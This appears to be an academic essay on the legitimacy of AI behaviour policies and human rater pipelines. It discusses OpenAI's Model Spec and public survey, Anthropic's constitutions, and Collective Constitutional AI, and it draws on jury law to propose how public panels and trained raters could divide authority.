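In the October 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI (2025) listed three goals, the third of which was to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. According to the March 2026 account, these goals should help to resolve ambiguities in the rest of the document. If the rules on political topics were ambiguous about whether to give an opinion, OpenAI's reputation would be a legitimate reason, under its own policy, to prefer a neutral summary. The company deserves credit for stating this openly, but a user has no particular reason to care about OpenAI's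 reputation.

OpenAI says it trains models towards the Spec and evaluates them against it, though it wrote the document mainly for people to read. The Spec usually describes how OpenAI expects its models to behave within about three months. After the October 2026 update, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that the company was exploring new ways to train them on it. The March account doesn't explain how the Spec relates to the instructions that human raters receive.

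The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec may not help raters much with hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so a reader can't learn from them how to handle difficult cases. If he is right, whoever settles those cases is still writing part of the policy.

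### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's first published constitution, from 2023, was a list of principles that its staff assembled from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model applied a single principle each time it judged which of two answers was better, and applied every principle many times during training.

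This procedure gave the list's authors an easily overlooked influence. Suppose that three principles on a list favour a reasoned opinion on the contested question, one favours a neutral summary, and the rest favour neither. If the model draws principles with equal probability, the opinion wins three-quarters of the comparisons in which the principle makes a difference. Helpfulness then outranks balance because the authors wrote more principles about it, even though nobody wrote that it should.

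In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long prose document addressed mainly to Claude, its AI model. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was the lead author, and several colleagues wrote or revised parts of it. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models, but it didn't put the text to a public vote. The Claude models' comments may have improved the draft, but they can't count as authorisation, because Anthropic had trained those models on its own earlier policies.

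Anthropic says it trains Claude to understand the constitution and uses the document when it generates and grades training data. It treats the constitution as the final authority, so more specific guidance should be consistent with it. This commitment is useful to an outsider challenging a confidential instruction, provided she can find out that the instruction exists.

### Collective Constitutional AI

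Anthropic had already tested a different approach in 2023 with a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project, in which members of the public contributed to the policy. Anthropic (2023) describes the participants as a roughly representative sample of 1,000 US adults. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes the method. Participants used an online platform called Polis to submit short statements and vote on whether they agreed with other people's. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and fine-tuned a language model to follow it.

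Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per participant. Most people therefore voted on only a small share of the statements, and nobody voted on the finished constitution as a whole.

To decide which statements had enough support, the researchers used a score that rewards agreement across groups. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote. Leaving aside a correction for small numbers of votes, the score for a statement s is

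consensus(s) = p₁(s) × p₂(s) × … × p_k(s)

where p₁ to p_k are the shares of each group who agree with the statement. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and that 90% of the first and 30% of the second want the assistant to give reasoned opinions on political questions. Overall support is 60%, but the score is only 0.27. A statement that 60% of each group supports has the same overall support and a score of 0.36. If 95% of each group thinks the assistant should be honest, that statement scores about 0.90.

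The score prevents a large group from writing the constitution alone, which is an advantage over a simple majority vote. It also tends to exclude statements on the questions that most divide people. In this example, the opposite statement, that the assistant should give only neutral summaries, would score even lower if everyone who rejected opinions supported it (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). A constitution that included only high-scoring statements would not address the contested question, so a rater or an AI grader would have to settle it.

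About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff wrote. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's across the nine dimensions the researchers tested, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that a company can accept outside principles without making its model worse, but weaker evidence about legitimacy, because a policy can reduce bias regardless of who writes it.

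When Anthropic trained Claude 3 in 2024, it used one principle from the project, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, but it did not adopt the public's constitution for its products. Anthropic had said that public input can reveal blind spots, and this looks like a case where it did.

Anthropic and its partner also made many smaller decisions as they removed some statements, merged others, and reworded them as instructions a model could apply. Some of this was unavoidable with more than a thousand statements. But Anthropic had never promised to follow the result, so the project did not meet Coyne's condition that the developer consent to be bound. It was a consultation, though a panel with real authority could use the same method.

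### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI's experiment began with an existing text. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people and an intention to consider much broader public input later. That August, OpenAI published the results of a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

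Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their ranking, and scored criteria for a good answer, including some they wrote themselves. They did not read the Model Spec. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, so someone who reviewed 20 prompts made 120. Preference raters do much the same work, but OpenAI used these participants' responses to revise the policy.

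OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the text. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

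An average agreement of 80% with the Spec can hide much disagreement about the questions for which public authority matters most. If people agreed with the Spec 84% of the time on nine-tenths of the material and 44% of the time on the rest, the average would still be 80%.

OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Where the text is vague, the ranker may have picked the answer that people usually like, and its agreement with the participants would then make the Spec look more popular than it is. A better test would also have several models and some people rank the answers using the same text.

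OpenAI turned disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the text and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference, but a researcher can't read the explanations of a million people. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows how many would have recognised their own views in them.

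Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey couldn't measure. OpenAI said public proposals were less likely to succeed if they would change the Spec's higher-ranking rules.

LLMBase, a website that summarised the results, reports that OpenAI clarified its rule on political content. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor's site, gives the old and new wording. The old rule allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new one allows political content for an "unspecified or broad audience", with the same exception, whatever the topic. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the September 2025 version of the Spec included several improvements based on the survey.

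OpenAI deferred a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. It also declined to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, despite substantial support among participants, because it feared individualised political targeting on a large scale. That is a good reason. A participant may reasonably find one persuasive letter harmless, but a company that might produce ten million of them has to consider their combined effect. Participants had judged individual answers, and OpenAI had not asked them to weigh this risk. A panel with the authority to decide would need to hear about the risk before voting.

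Under this procedure, staff would treat a 60% preference for reasoned opinions on the contested question as one consideration among several, and could keep the neutral summary. That is compatible with OpenAI's description of the project as early research, but calling the resulting rule the public's choice would be misleading.

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment and similar ways of gathering public feedback. But its release notes for the August 2026 update to the Spec don't mention a survey, and neither does its note on the October update, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Staff may have used public input without mentioning it in such short notes.

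### Does the public have to authorise the policy?

Both companies asked the public for advice and kept the final say. Whether that is a serious fault depends on whether a private company's policy needs public authority.

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that AI systems exercise a kind of authority when they take part in decisions about health, education and law, and that the people subject to it should help write the systems' principles. Citizens would deliberate on an AI constitution, and "AI courts" would develop case law to show how its principles apply. On contested questions, for example, citizens would choose between neutral summaries and reasoned opinions, and a court could later rule on whether the safety of vaccines counts as contested. The proposal would thus address gaps in the text as well as who writes it. But the argument suits an assistant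 that helps a government office decide who gets a benefit better than one that chats about inheritance tax, because a user can ignore a chatbot's opinion on tax but not a refusal of her benefit.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI all fail to give someone who reasonably disagrees with a morally controversial output either evidence that it is right or a political reason to accept it. If a rater pool favours reasoned opinions by 60% to 40%, someone in the minority learns that most raters disagree with her, but this doesn't prove her wrong. If she never agreed to a vote, it also isn't clear why the result should bind her. She has even less reason to accept an output because it follows a principle written by staff.

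The neutral summary may need less justification, because it doesn't ask the user to accept anyone's opinion. But somebody must still decide which questions are contested and which positions to include, and reasonable people disagree about that too.

Steingrüber and Baum, in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), compare letting the affected people decide with leaving the decision to ethics experts. Nobody can be certain which moral standards are right, or even how to find out, so experts can't prove that their policy deserves to be followed. A democratic procedure offers a political justification where a theoretical one isn't available, but the outcome may coerce people who voted against it. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment, public participation and safeguards against monopoly.

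The safeguards against monopoly matter a good deal for the contested question, because the 40% who want neutral summaries can avoid the majority's choice only if another assistant handles politics differently.

Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that calls for wide participation in decisions about AI rest on weak grounds, because those decisions don't generally need the kind of legitimation that participation would provide. He also thinks participation would duplicate existing institutions, create injustices by taking up a lot of people's time, overlook moral problems that it raises itself, and do little about the injustices that motivate the calls. He would rather make the administrative and executive bodies that already govern technology more democratic.

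On his view, a company could probably choose the neutral summary without a vote, and a public body could step in if an assistant's political answers became a public problem. His point about time is a good one, because the people most willing to spend evenings on an AI constitution are unlikely to resemble everyone else. Random selection and proper pay would reduce this problem but raise the cost.

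His claim that participation is redundant is harder to assess. Meta's rules on chatbots and children are evidence on both sides. Journalists got the rules changed, but only after the company had approved them. A panel that included parents would very likely have objected before then.

Coyne makes his case for public authority conditional on the calls to democratise AI being well founded, and cites Himmelreich as well as Steingrüber and Baum on that point. He also gives companies some right to set their product's voice. A newspaper may endorse a candidate without asking its readers, and most people accept this because the endorsement is public and other newspapers disagree with it. By the same reasoning, a company could choose either answer to the contested question. But an assistant gives its opinions in millions of private conversations that rivals and other users cannot see, so this reasoning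 justifies a company's choice less well than a newspaper's.

The right to set a product's voice also matters less if users can change that voice. In OpenAI's scheme, every rule has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule, but a user can override a default such as objectivity with an explicit instruction, for instance by asking for a one-sided essay in favour of a higher inheritance tax. The default for people who give no such instruction still needs justification, as does the list of rules that nobody can change. OpenAI calls defaults powerful, presumably because most people don't change them.

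Public authority is therefore most important for rules that users can't override and for political defaults in assistants that dominate a market, and it is least important for tone. OpenAI's survey was least likely to change the higher-ranking rules, which is the reverse of what this argument supports. A practical reason for OpenAI's order is that many of those rules guard against catastrophic harm, and a poorly informed majority could weaken them. A company worried about this could still have a panel review the rules after hearing the evidence.

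### When raters follow a different text

All these proposals assume that raters apply the same text the public debates, but raters may be applying a different one. OpenAI promises only that its public Model Spec is consistent with the behaviour it intends, and two very different sets of rater guidelines can both be consistent with the same public sentence.

Suppose a company's published policy requires its assistant to be objective about politics. In its confidential guidelines, the company could tell raters to mark down any answer that gives an opinion, or to mark down an opinion only if the answer leaves out the main objections to it. Both are reasonable interpretations of "objective". Raters who follow the first rule will prefer a neutral summary to a reasoned opinion, while those who follow the second may prefer the opinion. A critic who has only the published policy can't tell which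 rule produced the assistant's behaviour, and the company could switch rules without changing that policy.

OpenAI's survey provides evidence of such a gap. The researchers list as a limitation that the Spec is "inherently underspecified". They also say that they had access to the "gold-standard intended interpretation" during the internal review, but that the people who supplied it couldn't assess hundreds of thousands of rankings. Staff could therefore explain an intended meaning that readers couldn't fully recover from the text. If raters learn that meaning from staff, they apply a more detailed policy than the one the public can read.

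A company can also make policy by how it measures results. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an October 2025 news report, describes research in which OpenAI never defined "bias" but focused its tests on whether ChatGPT expressed political opinions as its own, amplified a user's emotional language or covered only one side. An assistant that gave its own reasoned opinion on a contested question would do badly on the first test, even if it described the other side fairly. Someone who wanted to challenge the rule against opinions would need to read the tests as well as the Spec.

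The October 2026 update may have widened the gap on style. According to Releasebot's copy of the release note, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance. The company may now leave style to the model's judgment, or it may still give raters or AI graders detailed instructions in private. This hardly matters for legitimacy under Coyne's argument about ownership, because a company is entitled to choose its assistant's tone. It matters more if a style rule affects substance. For example, a rule favouring short answers could lead raters to prefer political summaries that leave out minority positions.

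Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which a training process gives a false impression of ethical compliance. A published policy can contribute to this even if everything in it is true, if readers assume it settles choices the company makes elsewhere.

### What publication would have to include

To provide the accountability claimed for the instrument view, a developer would have to publish the instructions that determine labels, because the general policy doesn't determine them. These instructions include the raters' guidelines, the worked examples they train on, and staff rulings on difficult cases. If AI graders assign the labels, the developer would have to publish their prompts and name the models, because two models can apply the same instructions differently.

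The developer should also date each version and record who approved it and why. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec, so an assistant's behaviour may reflect an older policy. A person harmed by an assistant in May needs to know which version of the policy shaped that assistant, and it may not be the version that was on the company's website at the time.

A developer can reasonably keep some guidelines secret. Guidelines on weapons might list the details that an assistant should withhold, and people could use a full set of examples to find requests that the rules fail to catch. The developer could publish the subjects of the confidential sections and let independent reviewers read the sections themselves. There is no comparable reason to hide guidelines on political opinions or on how to talk to children.

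OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a small set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as possible. Outsiders can use them to see whether a model behaves as the Spec requires. But OpenAI chose the scenarios, and a test of the finished model doesn't show which instructions raters followed.

The developer could test the gap between its published policy and its confidential guidelines directly and fairly cheaply. It could take 1,000 pairs of answers that already have reference labels, give a group of outsiders the published policy, and ask which answer in each pair fits it better. A second group would do the same with the confidential guidelines. Suppose the second group matches the reference labels on 92% of pairs and the first on 74%. If both groups had the same training time and similar backgrounds, the 18-point difference would roughly measure how much policy the developer had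 kept private. An independent body should choose the pairs and report the result by subject, since the difference could be close to zero for computer code and very large for politics.

To make the policy's author answerable, the developer would need to go beyond publication by accepting outside objections, replying with reasons within a fixed time, and giving someone other than the author the power to send a rule back. The company's staff could still write the policy. A user who wanted reasoned opinions might still have her objection rejected, but she would know which rule applied, who had defended it and on what grounds.

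## Whether one system can use both kinds of rater

If someone other than the policy's author can send a rule back, that role could go to a panel drawn from the public. The system would then have both representatives and raters who apply the policy. Coyne thinks this can work, but only if the developer doesn't ask the same people to do both jobs on the same question.

### Why one pool can't do both jobs

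Coyne calls it "flatly inconsistent" to have one pool that extends the developer's judgment and also holds authority of its own. His argument has four premises:

1. Raters with authority get it from representing the public, not from the developer's wishes.
2. They therefore need to judge independently of the developer.
3. A developer that wants raters to extend its own judgment selects people who agree with it, calibrates them with worked examples, and overrules them when they deviate.
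4. Each of these practices suppresses their independence.

A developer that manages its pool this way therefore destroys the authority it hoped to get from it.

Screening does the most damage, and a few test questions are enough to cause it. Suppose 60% of the public prefer reasoned opinions on political questions, but the reference labels require neutral summaries. The hiring test has 20 items, four of them political, and a pass mark of 75%. Candidates follow their own taste on the political items and answer each of the other items correctly 90% of the time. Those who prefer neutral summaries nearly always pass, while those who prefer opinions pass about 51% of the time. The share of the pool that prefers opinions falls from 60% to 44%, so a majority vote among these raters now favors neutral summaries, as the developer wanted.

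*The Consensus Trap* (2026) makes the stronger claim that high agreement scores require removing divergent raters or their labels. This goes too far, because Röttger and colleagues got high agreement on hate speech from detailed guidelines alone. But removing dissenters does raise the score, so a high score is no evidence that the raters in a pool are independent.

Overruling raters has a similar effect. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) warns that when someone adjudicates raters' disagreements, models learn the adjudicator's perspective, even if the guidelines call for neutrality. It recommends releasing each rater's label alongside the final one, which would let readers see what the adjudicator changed. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 27 used people from outside the original pool of raters to settle the final labels, and that 78, more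 than half, didn't report who the raters were.

The premise about calibration is weaker. Representatives also need to understand the task, and a developer can explain what an assistant does without pushing them towards an answer. Coyne requires a representative's view to be reasonable and to be about harm rather than something else, so someone has to check that raters understand the word. The check should catch a rater who thinks "harmful" means "badly written", but not one who thinks a blunt answer is harmless. If the developer decides which views are reasonable, it can use the check to bring back its own preferences.

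Coyne's argument also applies to each question separately. The same person could apply the company's rules on tone and vote on political answers. But if the company hired her because she agrees with it about politics, she shouldn't vote on those answers.

### When the policy itself points to the community

Coyne thinks raters who extend the developer's judgment usually can't also give evidence, because they can't aim at both what the developer believes and what is true when the two differ. He allows an exception when the developer's own policy tells raters to track something else, such as the community's standard of harm. He doesn't apply this exception to the conflict described above.

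A developer cannot use this exception to get authority as well. Suppose its policy requires political answers of the kind most adults in the country want. The developer hires a representative sample, drops the agreement test, and finds that 60% prefer reasoned opinions. Its procedure now looks exactly like a panel's, but the raters have only given it information, and it has not promised to follow their preferences. It can still discard the result if it thinks the sample misjudged the country, and it can delete the rule next week if it dislikes the answers the rule requires.

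The developer could instead commit in writing to follow the panel's decisions for the next two years. The panel would then have authority, because the developer would have given up its right to overrule it, but the raters would no longer be extending anyone else's judgment. A policy that refers decisions to the community therefore gives raters one role or the other, not a mixture, depending on whether the developer can take the decision back.

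### Raters as witnesses to facts

Neither view properly accounts for a rater who knows a relevant fact, such as the pharmacist who spots a wrong dose. In Coyne's evidence model, she works like a witness. She differs from a representative panel because ignoring her would be irrational, while ignoring the panel would breach its authority. She isn't an instrument on this point either, because a policy's author can require correct doses but can't decide which doses are correct.

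A developer should choose raters who judge facts for their expertise, and adding more of them helps only if they tend to be right. If five pharmacists each judge a dose correctly 90% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right 99% of the time. But when most of the public shares a misconception, enlarging a representative panel makes its majority more likely to be wrong.

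Agreement between witnesses is a reasonable check, because they are all trying to find the same fact. Reference labels need more care. If a pharmacist disagrees with a label that the developer's staff wrote, the developer should look up the correct dose before retraining her.

### Coyne's allocation by task

Coyne recommends that developers split rating into separate qualities and build a suitable pipeline for each. To decide which role raters should have, he first asks what kind of standard applies. Some standards hold whatever anyone believes, and these call for evidence about facts. Others consist of what a community believes or values, and these call for evidence about the community. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and neither kind of standard settles the matter, raters can either extend the developer's judgment or exercise authority. Arguments about ownership, responsibility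 and democracy then help to choose between those two. He works through four examples:

| Task | Example | Role of raters | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extend the developer's judgment, perhaps with evidence | No correct answer, and the company owns the product |
| Political controversy | Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Exercise authority | There is a fact, but refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy |
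| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Give evidence about preferences | No objective answer, so community standards apply |
| Factual accuracy | Is a medication dose correct? | Give evidence about facts | There is a fact, and the developer knows no better than the raters |

The entry on political controversy combines the question of who won the election with the question of whether an assistant should discuss elections at all. The first is a question of fact, so by Coyne's own test it calls for witnesses, while the second is closer to a choice for the public. If the panel decides both together, it can vote on who won. It would be better to let the panel decide whether the assistant engages with a subject, and require that any factual claims the assistant then makes satisfy the experts, though the panel could still vote to withhold a true answer.

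Somebody also has to decide whether a question belongs under politics or under facts. If the developer's staff put vaccine safety under politics, a panel may vote for a neutral summary of a settled matter. If they put the right level of inheritance tax under facts, economists may decide something the public should decide. Coyne's table doesn't assign this decision to anyone, although it could matter more than any single vote.

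Offensiveness is hard to rate for a different reason. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) points out that most raters may miss coded language that members of the targeted minority recognise. If a phrase insults a group that makes up 2% of the population, an accurate survey of the whole community might find that almost nobody objects. The developer then needs people who know what the phrase means, and consults them for that knowledge rather than to sample opinion.

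Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle what the assistant should do. Coyne wants the developer to keep the percentage of people who object instead of reducing it to a yes or no. Suppose 30% of people find a quoted lyric offensive. The developer still has to decide whether that is enough to leave the words out, and whether the objections of the group the words insult should count for more. These are choices between values, so under Coyne's framework they call for the developer's judgment or the public's authority.

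His reason for the entry on factual accuracy is also too broad. Developers may know no more about doses than their raters do, but most raters are no better informed, so this is an argument for hiring pharmacists rather than trusting an ordinary pool. A pharmacist can say whether a dose is correct, but her training doesn't settle whether the assistant should give it to a user who has just mentioned suicide.

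Coyne admits that separate pipelines need more computing power than current practice. But he says some developers already separate a few qualities, and he cites experiments in which labels for separate aspects of an answer worked better than overall labels. He notes that helpfulness alone breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

### What a courtroom jury combines

A criminal jury looks like the mixture Coyne rules out. The court draws jurors from the community, as if they were representatives, and then instructs them to apply a law they didn't write. Coyne mentions juries only to show that authority and evidence can go together. He cites the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks people have reason to comply with verdicts both because juries track the truth and because courts select them randomly.

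In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why the selection of jurors matters. Louisiana called women for jury service only if they had declared in writing that they wished to serve. Women made up 53% of the people eligible in the district where Billy Taylor stood trial for kidnapping, but none of the 175 people called for jury service were women. The Court held that this violated his right to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community, even though he was a man. It wrote that juries guard against arbitrary power by bringing in the community's common sense, and that community participation is critical to public confidence in criminal justice.

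Louisiana allowed women on juries only if they volunteered, and over eleven months 12 of the 1,800 people drawn in that parish were women. Everyone who rates through a crowdwork site has also volunteered. A developer that wants its raters to have a jury's standing would therefore have to invite people at random, as courts do, instead of relying on sign-ups.

The ruling applies to the list from which courts draw jurors, not to the jury itself, and it lets states set relevant qualifications. By the same reasoning, the five raters who judge a pair of answers needn't mirror the public, as long as the developer draws them at random from a list that does.

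*Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), a later decision of the same court, concerned the removal of jurors for their views. Ardia McCree stood trial in Arkansas for killing a shop owner during a robbery. The state used one jury for both guilt and sentence, so the judge removed eight prospective jurors who said they could never vote for the death penalty. The jury convicted McCree but sentenced him to life in prison. He argued that the removals had made the jury more likely to convict. The court's majority assumed this was true but still ruled against him. It defined an impartial jury as "jurors who will conscientiously apply the law and find the facts", and said that opponents of the death penalty could serve if they were willing to set their beliefs aside.

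Screening raters by agreement only partly resembles this jury screening. The judge in Arkansas asked whether jurors could follow the law, not whether they would have convicted McCree, whereas a developer's test compares candidates' answers with the staff's. The difference matters little where the policy is clear, because a candidate who keeps choosing what it forbids either can't apply it or won't. But if the policy gives raters discretion, the test rejects people for using it differently from the staff.

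The Court made a similar distinction. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), it had overturned a death sentence because Illinois removed everyone with scruples about the death penalty from a jury that had very broad discretion over the sentence. It wrote that a jury with such discretion could do little more than "express the conscience of the community". In McCree's case, the majority said that jurors who decide guilt have less discretion, so an imbalance among them is less worrying. A developer following this reasoning would test raters only on pairs that the policy settles. If principles conflict in 15–20% of pairs, as Buyl and colleagues found for one list, a test of 20 random pairs would include, on average, three or four that shouldn't count.

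Justice Marshall, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the removals affected more than views on punishment. According to the studies he cited, the removals excluded at least 11–17% of potential jurors who could have judged guilt impartially, and those excluded were disproportionately Black people or women. The jurors who remained trusted defence lawyers less and worried less about wrongful convictions. The majority doubted that such studies could predict how real jurors behave. A developer can check for this effect much more easily, by comparing the backgrounds and political preferences of candidates who passed its test with those of candidates who failed.

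The case also raised the possibility of separating the two jobs. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Supreme Court reversed a lower court ruling that might have required two juries, one that included opponents of the death penalty to decide guilt and another to decide the sentence. The majority objected that much of the testimony would have to be given twice. This is a smaller problem for developers, because they can send the same file of prompts and answers to two pools of raters.

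Raters lack several things that make a jury's verdict worth accepting. Jurors hear both sides argue, deliberate together, and decide a single case. A rater usually works alone, hears no argument, and may judge thousands of pairs. An American judge also can't overturn a jury's acquittal, while a developer can delete any label. Courts instruct jurors and screen them to some extent, so neither practice always destroys independence. But juries keep their authority because the court controls the law and largely leaves the verdict to them. If a developer tests raters on the verdict and then corrects it, the raters resemble a jury but lack its authority.

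### A panel that writes the policy

One way to divide the labour is to have a representative panel write the policy and trained raters apply it. Collective Constitutional AI came close to this, but without a promise to follow the result. The full arrangement would have six steps:

1. The developer publicly commits to following the panel's policy for a fixed term.
2. An independent body draws 100 people at random and pays them to attend.
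3. The panel hears from experts, critics and the developer, then debates the text and votes on it.
4. Staff turn the text into rater guidelines and reference labels, and the panel approves both.
5. The developer hires raters who match these labels, and trains and overrules them as it would any other instruments.
6. Raters report cases that the text doesn't settle, and the panel decides them when it next meets.

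The panel has to approve the reference labels because staff could otherwise change the policy by deciding what counts as a correct application. Once the panel has approved them, the agreement test does not weaken its authority, because the test measures whether raters follow the public's representatives.

If the panel meets seven hours a day for five days, it takes 3,500 hours of members' time. Judging 100,000 pairs at three minutes each takes raters 5,000 hours. Recruitment, expert witnesses and later meetings would add to the total, but the time the panel needs doesn't rise with the number of pairs.

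Its main weakness is that panel members have to write rules before they see most of the cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Hart's two reasons why regulating the future is hard: lawmakers are relatively ignorant of the facts, and they haven't fully determined their own aims. A panel might vote for "balanced" political answers without having considered a question on which one side relies on a fabricated statistic. The first rater to see that question will have to guess what the panel would have wanted.

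### A panel that decides what the policy leaves open

The other arrangement starts with the cases. Caputo compares aligning a model with the work of a judge, whose reasons in one case guide later judges. In a rating system, trained raters would handle the cases that the policy settles, and a representative panel would decide the rest:

1. Raters apply the developer's policy and flag the pairs it doesn't settle.
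2. Staff group these pairs by the issue they raise.
3. The panel hears arguments about typical cases of each issue, votes, and publishes its reasons.
4. Raters apply these rulings as precedents to the remaining pairs.

Grouping the pairs is essential because reviewing them one by one would take the panel too long. If raters flag 15% of 100,000 pairs and 101 panel members spend three minutes on each, the panel needs about 76,000 hours. If staff can reduce the 15,000 pairs to 150 issues and each member spends half an hour on each issue, the panel needs about 7,600 hours, or 75 hours per member. This is still about twice the time needed to write a policy, and it excludes the raters' 5,000 hours.

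In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a related method and illustrate it with legal advice. They collected 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum, and asked 20 legal experts which details affect how an assistant should respond. For a question about a mobile game company selling its users' data, the experts mentioned the kind of data and whether any users were children. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the questions with such details changed. Under the proposal, members of the public would rate five kinds of response, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts, and their judgments would become precedents that supplement a written policy.

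This gives experts and the public suitable jobs. Lawyers know which facts change a legal answer, but they have no special right to decide how cautious an assistant should be. However, Feng and colleagues planned to collect the public's judgments from individual crowdworkers, who would be neither a random sample nor a deliberating panel. They were still working out how to tell when they had enough judgments.

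Some unclear cases don't need a panel. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tests two cheaper remedies: giving models interpretive instructions like those courts use, and rewriting rules until models apply them more consistently. Both showed initial promise. Staff could use these remedies where a rule is clumsily worded, but using them to choose between neutrality and helpfulness would take that decision away from the panel.

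The contested political question raises a more serious problem. The developer's policy clearly requires a neutral summary, so raters pick the summary and have nothing to flag, and the panel never learns that 60% of the public prefer a reasoned opinion. A panel that writes the policy can change the rule. But if the panel decides only what the policy leaves open, the developer can keep any subject away from it by writing a clear rule. Such a panel therefore also needs a way to examine clear rules, such as a right to review any rule that a fixed number of users challenge.

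### Settling conflicts between the parts

Both arrangements give staff a lot of influence over what the panel sees. In court, a judge decides which questions go to the jury, and a higher court can review that decision. A developer could similarly have an independent reviewer check a random sample of the pairs that raters treated as clear, and how staff grouped the others. This would cost far less than having the panel look at every pair.

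Conflicts also arise when a developer combines the scores from separate pipelines. Coyne admits that his proposal doesn't say how much weight each score should get, but he argues that any single score already contains such weights, and that developers can also ask whether the weights call for extension, evidence or authority. He is right that the problem isn't unique to his proposal, but someone still has to choose the weights.

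Suppose the panel's 60–40 preference gives the reasoned opinion a lead of 0.4 on the political score, while the company's style raters give the neutral summary a lead of 1.0 because it is shorter. If both scores count equally, the summary wins by 0.6. The opinion wins only if the political score counts more than 2.5 times as much as the style score. The developer could therefore get the answer it wanted by choosing the weights, without changing any votes.

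To prevent this, the developer could treat the panel's rulings as limits rather than scores. It would first discard answers that break a ruling, then use its own style preferences to choose among the rest. Experts would check the facts behind a ruling. If the panel had relied on a false claim, they could send the ruling back with the evidence, but they couldn't replace it with their own.

The developer may also need to act quickly if a ruling turns out to be dangerous. It could suspend the ruling, publish its reasons, and ask an independent body to decide within 30 days whether the suspension should stand. If the developer could make the suspension permanent on its own, the panel would only be giving advice.
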